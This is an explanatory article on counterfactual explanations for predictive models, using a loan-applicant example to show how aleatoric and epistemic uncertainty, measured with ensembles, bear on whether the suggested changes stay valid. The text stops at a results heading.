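# Judging whether a counterfactual explanation is valid by its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

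## What a counterfactual explanation promises and how it can fail

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a predictive model would have to differ for the model to give a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using these explanations to help people understand automated decisions that affect them without having to understand how the model works internally. In its standard example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. The explanation may help her understand the decision, contest it, or decide what to do next. This last use, called recourse, depends most on the explanation being right, since the applicant may spend years raising her income because of it. In the meantime the lender may replace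 the model, and even an accepted applicant may fail to repay. The model's uncertainty about the changed input, split into two parts with different causes, can give some warning of these failures.

The lender's model is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "grant" and "refuse". The lender builds it from training data, which consists of records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income and number of open loans, and a known outcome, repaid or defaulted. Most classifiers compute a predicted probability, such as a 5% chance of repayment, and then compare it with a threshold. Every possible applicant can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the predicted probability equals the threshold, and it separates applicants who get the loan from those who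 do not. The refused applicant's record is called the factual input, and the changed record, with the higher income, is the counterfactual.

### The nearest accepted input

In its simplest form the search looks for the closest input with a different predicted class. Write x for the factual input, x′ for a candidate, f for the model and d for a measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual is the x′ that makes d(x, x′) as small as possible while f(x′) differs from f(x). Wachter and colleagues turned the condition on the class into a penalty and minimised

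λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score they wanted the model to give and λ sets how much a miss costs. They solved for x′, raised λ, and solved again until the model's score came close enough to the target. For the distance they suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. This puts pounds of income and numbers of loans on a common scale, and it favours explanations that change only a few features.

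The solution tends to sit right at the decision boundary. Suppose a candidate lay well inside the accepted region. One could then move it slightly back toward the factual input, which would shorten the distance and leave the predicted class as it was, so the candidate could not have been the nearest one. The argument stops working only at the boundary itself. (Features that come in whole numbers, such as open loans, can force the nearest candidate somewhat further in.)

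Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived the step from the factual input to the counterfactual for a model whose score is linear near the factual input, f(x) = w·x + b. For a target score s, the step is w multiplied by (s − f(x))/‖w‖². A target of s = 0 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.5. For example, an invented lender scores the applicant at 0.2 times her income in thousands of pounds, minus 9. At £30,000 she scores −3, which is a predicted probability of repayment of about 5%. The formula gives a step of 3/0.2 = 15, so the advice is to earn £45,000. The advice is accurate about the model, but £45,000 is the only income at which the model gives her a 50% chance of repaying.

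### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In a well-known case, an image classifier labels a model turtle as a rifle. Searching for an adversarial example is nearly the same as searching for a counterfactual explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that for a locally linear model with a target score of 0, DeepFool, a standard attack on classifiers, computes the same step as the one given above. Wachter and colleagues had already described DeepFool's output as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in what their features mean to people. On their account, a person can make sense of a change in income, but not of a change in thousands of pixel values.

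Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees. Suppose a classifier labels every picture of a digit correctly. We can still look for the picture nearest to a given 3 that the classifier labels as a 9, and it will be a real 9. But this classifier has no adversarial examples, because it misclassifies nothing. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. In Freiesleben's loan example, a higher salary and one loan fewer make a counterfactual, whereas an applicant who gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, on a form that nobody checks, has found an adversarial example. The argument works as a point of definition, but if a counterfactual may be misclassified, then calling something a counterfactual doesn't guarantee that the classifier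 is right about the real case.

Freiesleben also explains why the search so often finds errors in image classifiers. Training pictures fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements, and pictures of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with another label is probably unlike anything in the training data. Tables with a few meaningful columns carry less of this risk, but still some. When Wachter and colleagues used a poorly scaled distance to search law students' records, the search gave fractional values for race, which the data coded only as 0 or 1. After they restricted race to those two values, the search proposed a grade-point average of −1.6 for a student who had 3.7.

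### Three senses of validity

Current-model validity means that the model in use gives the counterfactual the desired class. To check it, the lender runs the model once on the changed record. The check is worth making because some search methods return counterfactuals that fail it. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) reports that on a wine-quality dataset, the model gave the desired class to only 72.8% of the candidates from ROAR-LIME, a method that searches on a simple local approximation of the model. If the model outputs only a class, the answer is yes or no, and an uncertainty estimate adds nothing. If the lender instead tells the applicant that she would have a 50% or 90% chance of repaying, an uncertainty estimate can add information, because the data may support that number well or badly.

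The applicant will probably not face the same model when she comes back. Validity after retraining means that a later model, or another equally good one, also gives the counterfactual the desired class. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records, Kostrzewa and Zięba generated counterfactuals with Wachter and colleagues' method and found that 99.9% were valid for the current model. They then tested them on 200 altered versions of each network, made by changing the random starting point, resampling the training data or changing the architecture. On average, only 52.1% of the valid counterfactuals remained valid. Yet even the most disruptive kind of alteration reversed fewer than 5% of predictions on ordinary test cases, averaged over the benchmark's four datasets. Counterfactuals fail far more often because the search places them at the boundary, where a small shift is enough to change the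 class. Methods built to withstand retraining did better, mostly by requiring larger changes.

A counterfactual has true-outcome validity if the real case it describes has the desired outcome, whatever any model predicts. For the applicant, this means that with £45,000 she would in fact repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) points out that search methods typically aim only to change the deployed model's prediction, whatever happens to the person's true qualifications. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening, but she is as infected as before. In simulations where the true outcome was known and such gaming took less effort than real improvement, they found that ordinary counterfactuals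 almost never changed the true outcome. On one dataset about programmers, every recommendation was to polish the GitHub profile, for example by adding commits.

The same simulations also bear on the boundary problem. In one setting, every feature was a true cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. The simulations tested causal recourse, a method related to counterfactual search that accounts for how changing one feature alters the others. People who followed its advice did improve, but only about half of them reached the good outcome, because the method aimed for a predicted probability of 0.5. If an accurate model gives applicants a 50% chance of the good outcome, about half will miss it, even if none of them gamed the model.

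Failures of true-outcome validity can also make counterfactuals fail after retraining. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, consider what happens when many rejected people follow the same advice. If the advice improves a signal of ability without improving ability itself, the signal loses its predictive value, and the next model gives it less weight. In a college-admission setting, using a causal model fitted to real data, they found that refitting the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactuals by nearly 80%. They had made the signal easier to change than ability, so the figure shows how bad the effect can get and doesn't estimate a typical case.

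All of this assumes that the applicant carries out the change exactly, which people seldom do. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) measures this problem with a recourse invalidation rate, which is 0 if the imprecise change always gets the same class as the recommended one and 1 if it never does. For the invented lender, an applicant who aims at £45,000 and lands above or below it equally often has a rate of 0.5. If the advice had been £50,000, where the predicted probability is about 73%, she could fall up to £5,000 short and still get the loan, but the target would be harder to reach. People also tend to carry out larger changes less exactly. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) models the error as growing with the number and size of the steps, so raising savings by $50,000 leaves more room for deviation than raising them by $500. This is uncertainty about which input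 the model will receive, and it remains even if the model never changes.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Someone about to toss a coin she knows to be fair cannot say how it will land, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes that even after she has watched a million tosses, her confidence in heads on the next one stays at 50%. If she doesn't know the coin's bias, she also has epistemic uncertainty about that bias, which she can reduce by tossing the coin. After a thousand tosses she will know the bias quite well. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right.

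For the loan, aleatoric uncertainty comes from everything that affects repayment but isn't on the application form. Among borrowers with the same income and number of open loans, some will fall ill or lose their jobs, and more records of the same kind would not show which ones. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a new feature, such as job security, may reduce aleatoric uncertainty by separating borrowers who previously looked identical. It often also raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features needs more data to fit. The usual description of aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible" therefore holds only for a fixed set of recorded features.

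Epistemic uncertainty is high where the lender has few comparable records. If hardly any past borrowers earned £45,000 while holding six open loans, several models may fit the training data equally well but disagree about such a borrower. According to *JUCAL* (2026), knowing the exact probability of each outcome for an input would remove all epistemic uncertainty about it, even if each probability were 50%.

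*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) connected the two kinds of uncertainty to two ways a counterfactual can be a poor explanation. An unrealistic counterfactual, such as a house whose garage has become 100 small rooms, lies far from the training data and should have high epistemic uncertainty. An ambiguous one, such as a house that one buyer would value above $300,000 and another below it, should have high aleatoric uncertainty. Both kinds also bear on validity. If epistemic uncertainty is high because equally good models disagree, the next training run may well produce a model that refuses the applicant. If aleatoric uncertainty is high because people with the same features have mixed outcomes, she may default even though every model accepts her. Neither kind of uncertainty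 reveals the problem with the cough drops, since both describe people who had the recorded features in the ordinary course of things, not people who changed them in order to pass.

A single predicted probability does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Suppose the hypothetical lender's model gives 50% at £45,000. The training data may have contained many such borrowers, half of whom repaid, or it may have contained almost none. Telling these cases apart requires a range of plausible probabilities, which practitioners usually get by training several models for the same task and comparing their predictions.

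## Measuring the two uncertainties and reading what they say

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Its members give a range of predicted probabilities, but a lender who averages them into one number loses that range. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that someone who treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely will average over them and give heads a probability of 1/2, the same as someone who knows the coin is fair. Any measure that separates the two uncertainties therefore has to use the members' individual predictions.

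### Splitting the entropy

To keep noise and ignorance apart, practitioners usually start from entropy, a measure of how hard an outcome is to predict. If the predicted probability of repayment is p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the outcome is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. H is symmetric around p = 0.5, so a 60% and a 40% chance of repayment have the same entropy.

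Suppose an ensemble has M members, and they give the same applicant the probabilities p₁, …, p_M, with average p̄. Total uncertainty (TU) is the entropy of the average, aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the average of the members' entropies, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the difference:

TU = H(p̄)

AU = (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M

EU = TU − AU

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived this split for neural networks, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes the entropy split as the most widely used. Picking one member removes all doubt about which model to use, so any entropy left in its prediction must come from noise in the outcome, at least as that member estimates it. Averaging this entropy over the members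 gives AU, and EU is the extra entropy that comes from mixing their predictions. EU cannot be negative because the curve of H bends downward everywhere, which makes the entropy of the average probability at least as large as the average of the members' entropies. EU is zero only if every member gives the same probability.

Suppose the lender has trained five models and is considering two counterfactuals for the refused applicant who earns £30,000. Counterfactual A raises her income to £47,000, which many past borrowers earned. Counterfactual B keeps her income at £30,000 and gives her £80,000 in savings, which hardly any past borrowers on her income had. The numbers are invented.

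| Counterfactual | Members' probabilities of repayment | Mean | TU (bits) | AU (bits) | EU (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.093 | 0.878 |

For A, every member's prediction has an entropy of H(0.6) = 0.971 bits, so the average is also 0.971 and no EU remains. For B, a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of 0.081 bits, and a probability of 0.02 has 0.141, so AU is (4 × 0.081 + 0.141)/5 = 0.093. The other 0.878 bits are EU, which comes from disagreement between the members. The average prediction is 60% for both, but A's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric and B's is mostly epistemic. If the members are right about A, four in ten borrowers like her default, and more records of the same kind will not change that. For B, the lender doesn't know whether nearly all such borrowers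 repay or hardly any.

EU is also the mutual information between the outcome and the model, or how much one can expect to learn about which model is right from seeing the outcome. For example, each member starts with a weight of 20%, and a borrower matching B gets a loan and repays it. Bayes' rule changes each weight in proportion to the probability that the member gave to repayment, so the three members at 0.99 now hold 99% of the weight. If the borrower had defaulted, the other two would hold 98.5%, so a single record nearly settles which members are right in either case. For A, the weights stay at 20% whatever happens, because every member gave the outcome the same probability.

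Depeweg and colleagues used this property to decide where to collect data. In one test they drew 750 points from a curve whose noise varied, with many points in the centre and at the edges and few in between. EU was highest where the points were sparse, but TU did not pick out those places because it also rises with noise. They then used EU or TU to select new training data for networks over 150 rounds. On two of three problems, EU led to clearly better predictions on held-out data than TU, and on the third the results were about equal.

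One of these problems also shows that EU depends on more than how few records lie nearby. In it, a simulated system sends an agent back to its starting edge whenever the agent crosses the opposite edge. EU was highest in a corner next to the edge where this jump happens, although the data were scarcest in a different corner. Behaviour near the jump is harder to learn, so the model needs more data there. A lender who checks only the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest past borrower could miss this kind of uncertainty.

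### Other sources of the estimates

An ensemble approximates a full probability distribution over models. A Bayesian neural network represents such a distribution more directly by assigning a probability distribution to each weight. The lender repeatedly draws a set of weights and makes a prediction with it. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one ordinary network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and if the lender keeps it on afterwards, each pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction. With either method, the lender uses the repeated predictions as p₁, …, p_M in the formulas. Ensemble members can also be decision trees, which many lenders already use for tabular data.

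The choice of method affects how the uncertainty is split. When Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations for Bayesian networks, their preferred one divided the uncertainty much as a slow reference method did, but variational Bayes, a common alternative, did not. The number of models in an ensemble also affects the result. If one training run in five would produce a model that rejects a given counterfactual, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no such model, and its EU could then be close to zero. With twenty members, the number that Sokol and colleagues trained, the chance is about 1%. All of these methods require access to the model's training or its internals. An outsider who can only submit records and see the decisions can't use them, and Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't extend to that case.

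Variance is an alternative to entropy. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, a probability p implies a variance of p(1 − p). The total uncertainty is then p̄(1 − p̄), the aleatoric part is the average of the members' p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities. For A, the total of 0.24 is entirely aleatoric. For B, the same total splits into 0.012 aleatoric and 0.228 epistemic, so variance gives the same diagnosis as entropy. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, favour variance, partly because the entropy measures lack some properties expected of an uncertainty measure. Variance also gives a separate figure for each class. With two classes the figures are equal, but a hospital choosing among several diagnoses may care most about its uncertainty over the one that calls for costly treatment.

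*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) relates the two versions by approximating the entropy curve with a parabola around the average prediction. For two classes, this makes EU in bits roughly equal to the variance of the members' probabilities divided by 1.39 × p̄(1 − p̄). For members at 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65, the exact calculation and the approximation both give an EU of 0.003 bits. For B, whose members are almost as far apart as possible, the approximation gives 0.69 bits instead of 0.878. A lender therefore can't use a fixed factor to convert a threshold for acceptable EU between bits and variance.

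### Two reasons for falling short

Sokol and colleagues argue that falling short because of AU means something different from falling short because of EU. Validity comes in degrees when the model outputs probabilities, although search methods usually treat it as yes or no. Both A and B are 40 percentage points short of certainty. A falls short because of mixed labels, meaning that borrowers with the same recorded features have had different outcomes. Another lender with the same application form and ten times the data would find the same mixture. B falls short because the data are sparse, which leaves the position of the decision boundary unsettled. With ten times the data, the lender's estimate for B would probably move a long way, in a direction nobody can predict.

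Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss an objection from Bayesian decision theory that someone who has to decide now can ignore the source of the uncertainty, since only the average probability affects the expected result. A lender deciding on one loan today faces the same 60% chance of repayment whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. They answer that people can often postpone a decision or gather information first. This answer suits recourse well, because the applicant will come back months or years later and the lender can collect data in the meantime.

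The distinction also matters when many people receive the same advice. If 100 applicants carry out A, about 60 will repay. If 100 carry out B, and each of the five members is equally likely to be right, there is a 60% chance that about 99 repay and a 40% chance that only one or two do. A lender might accept the risk in A as an ordinary cost of business but be unwilling to risk its loan book on B.

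AU and EU don't show which class the model favours, so one has to check the average prediction before applying them to the three senses of validity. Five members that all give 0.4 have the same AU and EU as counterfactual A, but the lender would refuse the loan. The table below therefore assumes an average above the 50% threshold.

| AU | EU | Current-model validity | Validity after retraining | True-outcome validity | What might help |
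|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Valid by a wide margin | Likely, if the new data resemble the old | Likely for people who had these features in the ordinary course of things | Usually nothing |
| High | Low | Valid by a narrow margin | Doubtful if the average is close to the threshold | Doubtful, because many comparable people had the bad outcome | A new feature that separates the outcomes, or a different counterfactual |
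| Low | High | Depends on which model makes the decision | Doubtful, because equally good models disagree | Unknown | More examples near the counterfactual, or a different counterfactual in a region with more data |
| High | High | Narrow margin, and depends on the model | Doubtful | Unknown, and perhaps mixed | More examples before anything else, or a different counterfactual |

"High" and "low" have no fixed thresholds here, but a lender could set them by comparison with ordinary cases. With two classes, AU and EU add up to at most 1 bit, so they can't both be close to their maximum. For example, members that predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 give an AU of 0.734 and an EU of 0.237, which is a substantial amount of each.

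Current-model validity depends on EU only through the choice of model. If the lender decides by the ensemble's average, B gets the loan today. If it uses a single member of the ensemble, B gets the loan under three of the five members and is refused under the other two.

Retraining can still overturn a counterfactual with low EU. Suppose three members give 0.51 and two give 0.49. Two of the five predict refusal, yet EU is only about 0.0003 bits because the probabilities are almost identical. Nearest counterfactuals usually lie this close to the decision boundary, which fits Kostrzewa and Zięba's finding that retraining overturned about half of them. Conversely, members that range from 0.6 to 0.99 have a noticeable EU although they all predict approval. It therefore helps to look at the members' separate predictions as well as EU when judging whether a counterfactual will stay valid after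 retraining.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, uses those separate predictions. The method takes a set of models that perform about equally well, which may include linear models, neural networks and decision trees. Among changes within a limit on effort, it searches for the one with the highest minimum score across the set. A's minimum score is 0.6 and B's is 0.01. A change that every model accepts may not exist, either because it would take too much effort or because the models' accepted regions don't overlap. Jabbari also found that requiring acceptance by a more diverse set can substantially reduce the success rate.

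This result means that when an ensemble's members are all alike, they will disagree little, and the resulting low EU will come partly from how the lender built the ensemble. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which uses agreement among ensemble members as its signal of robustness, similarly warns that the protection may fail if the real model change falls outside the variation in the ensemble.

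Counterfactual B's low AU is weak evidence of true-outcome validity. The 0.093 bits is an average of noise estimates from five models that contradict each other. Some predict that most borrowers matching B would repay and others that most would default, and both can't be right. It's also possible that half would repay, a rate that none of the models gave. While EU is high, AU reflects how confident each model is and is a poor measure of how predictable the outcomes are. This is why the table lists collecting more examples as the first step when both quantities are high.

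### More examples or a new feature

More examples can help with B but not with A. Even for B, the right examples may be hard to get, because a lender normally observes repayment only on the loans it grants. It would have to lend to some people with low incomes and large savings to learn whether they repay.

A new feature can lower the AU of counterfactual A. Suppose that half of the borrowers who match A have permanent jobs and repay 90% of the time, while the other half have temporary jobs and repay 30% of the time, so that together they still repay 60% of the time. If the lender records the type of job, AU falls from 0.971 bits to 0.469 for the permanent employees and 0.881 for the temporary ones. But for an applicant with a temporary job, the chance of repayment drops to 30%, and counterfactual A no longer gets her the loan. Each group also contains only half of the records, so EU may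 rise.

A lender can sometimes get the extra information from one applicant, without adding a column to the training data, if the model can already use it. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) describes a credit applicant who is refused after giving only basic details, then supplies more information, with increasing effort or loss of privacy, until a usable counterfactual appears. One piece of information can make another relevant. For instance, a past illness may have no bearing on whether someone pays reliably until the lender learns of a missed payment that the illness could explain.

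The method chooses the next feature by how much it adds to the explanation relative to its cost. On seven financial and medical datasets, it needed substantially fewer features than existing methods, with comparable accuracy. However, it aims to find new ways to change the decision rather than to lower AU, so an applicant could end up with more options and still have mixed outcomes at each of them.

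### Raising the target probability

A lender might hope to avoid the diagnosis by demanding a higher predicted probability. Sokol and colleagues remark that raising the probability of the desired class lowers TU and both of its parts, but this is only partly true with two classes.

With two classes, raising the average probability of the desired class lowers TU only once that average is above 0.5. Under the simple income model described earlier, the applicant's original record has a predicted probability of about 5% and a TU of 0.28 bits. Raising her income to £45,000 takes the probability to 50% and TU to its maximum of 1 bit, so the search for the nearest counterfactual leads to the most uncertain point. Beyond the boundary, TU drops to 0.84 bits at £50,000 and 0.28 at £60,000. With three classes, TU can rise even as the probability of the desired class increases above 0.5. For example,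 if that probability goes from 0.5 to 0.55 while the other two change from 0.5 and 0 to 0.225 each, the entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.44.

A fall in TU also doesn't guarantee that both parts fall. Suppose we move from A, where every member gives 0.6, to a counterfactual where four members give 1 and one gives 0. The average rises to 0.8 and TU falls from 0.971 to 0.722 bits. AU falls to 0, but EU rises from 0 to 0.722. A lender who looked only at the average would prefer the new counterfactual, even though all five equally good models accepted A and one of them rejects the new point with complete confidence. Conversely, moving from B to a point where all five members give 0.8 removes the EU but raises AU from 0.093 to 0.722.

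A high target limits both parts, since neither can be larger than TU. An average probability of at least 0.95 caps TU at 0.286 bits, so both parts must be small. In a small ensemble, a high target also rules out serious disagreement. If five members average 0.95, their probabilities add up to 4.75, and because four of them can contribute at most 4, the fifth must be at least 0.75. A member can fall below 0.5 only in an ensemble of eleven or more.

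The same arithmetic applies to the variance measure. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, accept a counterfactual only if its average probability is at least 1 − δ and the variance across models is at most ε. They limit the variance because a high value implies that some plausible versions of the model already place the counterfactual near or beyond the boundary, so a modest update could reverse the decision. But when the average probability is p̄, the variance cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄). With δ = 0.05, the value in one of their examples, any counterfactual that meets the probability requirement has a variance of at most 0.0475, so a higher ε has no effect.

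Even when TU is low, how it splits into aleatoric uncertainty and EU can matter. If twenty ensemble members all give a repayment probability of 0.95, none of them rejects the applicant, but about one comparable borrower in twenty defaults, and the lender bears that risk. If nineteen give 1 and one gives 0, the average is still 0.95 and TU is still 0.286 bits, but one model in twenty rejects her, so she may lose the loan after a routine model update. Sokol and colleagues also found that minimising EU directly produced counterfactuals closer to real records than maximising the target probability did, so a high probability is an imperfect substitute for measuring EU.

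This substitute also requires a large change from the applicant. Under the simple income model, a 95% target means an income of almost £60,000, twice what she earns now. If EU is low and the lender can accept some defaults, requiring that income would put the loan out of her reach for little benefit.

### At the point, around it, and along the path

The calculations so far apply only to the exact counterfactual. An applicant who aims for an income of £47,000 may end up at £45,500 or £48,000, where the uncertainty may be different. Sokol and colleagues therefore also average EU over a ball, a set of random points within a chosen distance of the counterfactual, and require that average to be close to zero. This condition expresses connectedness, the idea that a counterfactual should have real support around it. An isolated past borrower can lead every ensemble member to make the same prediction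 at one point, while their predictions may still differ a short distance away. Averaging over the ball would detect those differences, which a measurement at the single point would miss.

The radius of the ball should match the likely error in carrying out the change, which varies by feature. Averaging can also obscure a single neighbour with high EU. If nine of ten sampled neighbours have no EU and the tenth has 0.878 bits, the average is only 0.088, but an applicant who lands near the tenth is no better off than under B. A lender could check the highest value as well. Features that take whole numbers or categories are also a problem, because a ball around a record with two open loans includes impossible records with 2.3. Sokol and colleagues discarded all non-continuous features in their experiments.

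Path measures cover the intermediate states between the factual input and the counterfactual. They matter to someone who makes the change in stages and may have to stop halfway, such as an applicant who first pays off a loan and then looks for a better job. They don't directly indicate whether the counterfactual will remain valid after the model is retrained, or whether an applicant who reaches it will repay, because every path to it ends with the same features.

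One approach scores a path by how well it follows the data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes the version in FACE, an algorithm that moves from the factual input to the counterfactual through real training records. FACE adds up the negative logarithm of the data density along the route, weighted by length, and prefers the lowest total. A direct route of length 2 through a region with density 0.01 scores 2 × 4.6 = 9.2, while a detour of length 5 through a region with density 0.5 scores 5 × 0.69 = 3.5, so FACE would choose the detour. The score doesn't measure outcomes, so a route can stay in dense regions and still end among borrowers who default as often as they repay.

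Sokol and colleagues want a path to have low EU throughout and low AU towards its end, and to cross the decision boundary where AU is high or the two uncertainties are balanced. The entropy formula helps to explain the last condition. At a threshold of 50%, every crossing has a TU of exactly 1 bit, which is divided between AU and EU. If it is mostly AU, the models agree on where the boundary lies, and the applicant passes through an area where outcomes are mixed. If it is mostly EU, the models disagree about the boundary's position, and she can't tell at which stage she has crossed it. A balanced mixture is hard to reconcile with the demand for low EU along the whole path, because low EU at the crossing means that nearly all of the bit is AU.

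*QUCE* (Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues, 2025) reduces uncertainty along the path to a counterfactual as well as at its end. The path starts at the factual input and proceeds in small steps, each of which lowers a weighted sum of terms for the desired class, distance and uncertainty. The uncertainty term is the loss of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training records and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of record well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a high loss means that a record fits the training data poorly. This loss resembles the part of EU that comes from sparse data, but it does not separate AU from EU. It does not measure whether classifiers disagree about a record or whether people who match it have had mixed outcomes.

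Duell and colleagues compared three kinds of path on seven datasets, five of them made of synthetic cancer records, with 1,000 points along each path. The loss, averaged over the seven test sets, was 0.78 for QUCE's own paths and 1.23 for those of AGI, an earlier method that follows the classifier's gradients towards a different class. Some advantage for QUCE was expected, since it minimises the same type of loss that the comparison measured. A straight line from the factual input to QUCE's counterfactual is a more informative comparison, and its loss averaged 0.80. The straight line tied with QUCE's path on two test sets and did slightly better on another. Most of QUCE's advantage over AGI therefore seems to come from where its paths end, with very little from the route they take.

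## Searching for counterfactuals with low uncertainty

A lender can measure AU and EU after finding a counterfactual, or it can search specifically for counterfactuals where both are low. The second approach makes sense if ordinary searches tend to end in regions where the model had little training data. *The Uncertainty of Counterfactuals in Deep Learning* (Brown, Talbert and Talbert, 2021) compares the EU of neural networks at original inputs with their EU at counterfactuals generated from those inputs. EU was higher at the counterfactuals in three of four data sets. The experiments also suggest a possible connection between this gap and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which tends to be high for records unlike its training data. Such a connection would be consistent with ordinary searches leading away from the data. Four data sets are too few to show how common the problem is.

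### Realism and ambiguity

Schut and colleagues proposed a search that avoids uncertain places, so that its counterfactuals would be both realistic (low EU) and unambiguous (low AU). By "realistic" they mean likely among the training examples of the desired class. A very small house in a cheap area may be an ordinary house, but it isn't a realistic example of an expensive one. If y′ is the desired class, Bayes' rule gives

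p(x′ | y′) ∝ p(y′ | x′) × p(x′)

The classifier already gives p(y′ | x′), the probability of the desired class. The other factor, p(x′), is how common inputs like x′ are in the training data. Earlier methods estimated p(x′) with a separate generative model, such as an autoencoder, which takes extra work to train and maintain and doesn't suit every data set. Schut and colleagues used EU instead, reasoning that a Bayesian classifier should be more certain near its training data than far from it. EU is only a rough substitute for p(x′), since it also depends on how hard the outcome is to learn near x′.

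Schut and colleagues started from a loss with two terms, cross-entropy and predictive entropy. Predictive entropy is the same quantity as TU, so it covers both kinds of uncertainty. Cross-entropy is −log p̄, where p̄ is the ensemble's average probability for the desired class, so it falls to zero as p̄ rises to 1. They argued that any input that minimises cross-entropy also minimises predictive entropy. If the desired class has a probability of 1, every other class has a probability of 0, and the entropy is 0, its lowest possible value. They therefore dropped the entropy term and minimised cross-entropy alone, which left no weight to tune between the two terms. Their search never calculates AU or EU, and the word "implicit" in the paper's title refers to this.

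### Changing one feature at a time

Cross-entropy puts no limit on how much the search may change. To keep the changes few, Schut and colleagues adapted the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), a method for making adversarial examples. Their version starts from the factual input and repeats these steps:

- Find the feature with the strongest effect on the loss, leaving out any feature that has already reached its maximum number of changes.
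- Move that feature by a fixed amount in the direction that favours the desired class, and keep it within its permitted range.
- Stop if the average probability of the desired class has reached a chosen threshold, or if the search has used up its steps.

The experiments used a threshold of 0.99 and let each feature change at most five times. On images of digits, each step changed the brightness of one pixel by a fifth of its full range, so five steps could turn a black pixel white. A user can lock features that nobody can change, such as the location of a house.

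Like the earlier 95% target, this threshold limits AU and EU by capping TU, here at 0.081 bits with two classes and about 0.11 bits with the ten classes of digits. In an ensemble of twenty networks, no network can give the target class a probability below 0.8, so all twenty predict that class. However, the algorithm can reach its step limit before it meets the threshold. Schut and colleagues offer a setting that makes it fail when this happens, and a lender that wants every counterfactual to meet the threshold would need to switch it on. Under the simple income model, meeting the threshold would also raise the applicant's target income to about £68,000.

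The algorithm also penalises disagreement between ensemble members because it averages their individual cross-entropies instead of taking the cross-entropy of their average probability. For counterfactual A, where all five members give 0.6, the loss is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). For counterfactual B, where three members give 0.99 and the others give 0.02 and 0.01, the loss is 1.71. The cross-entropy of the average probability would be 0.51 for both. Averaging the losses favours A because a member that confidently predicts default adds a large penalty.

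Two recent methods average over models in different ways. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) trains a network to produce counterfactuals in a single pass, and rewards it for the average log probability of the desired class over a distribution of plausible models. Like Schut and colleagues' loss, this heavily penalises a candidate if some models give the desired class a very low probability. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) shows that the usual distance-minimising search is equivalent to finding the most probable point of a distribution over counterfactuals, and mixes the distributions from several models to allow for uncertainty about which model is right. With cross-entropy as the loss, equal weights and Kinjo's default settings, the mixture scores a candidate by the plain average of the models' probabilities for the desired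 class and by its closeness to the factual input. The scores of A and B would then differ only because of their distances from the applicant.

### Results on digits, tumours and house prices

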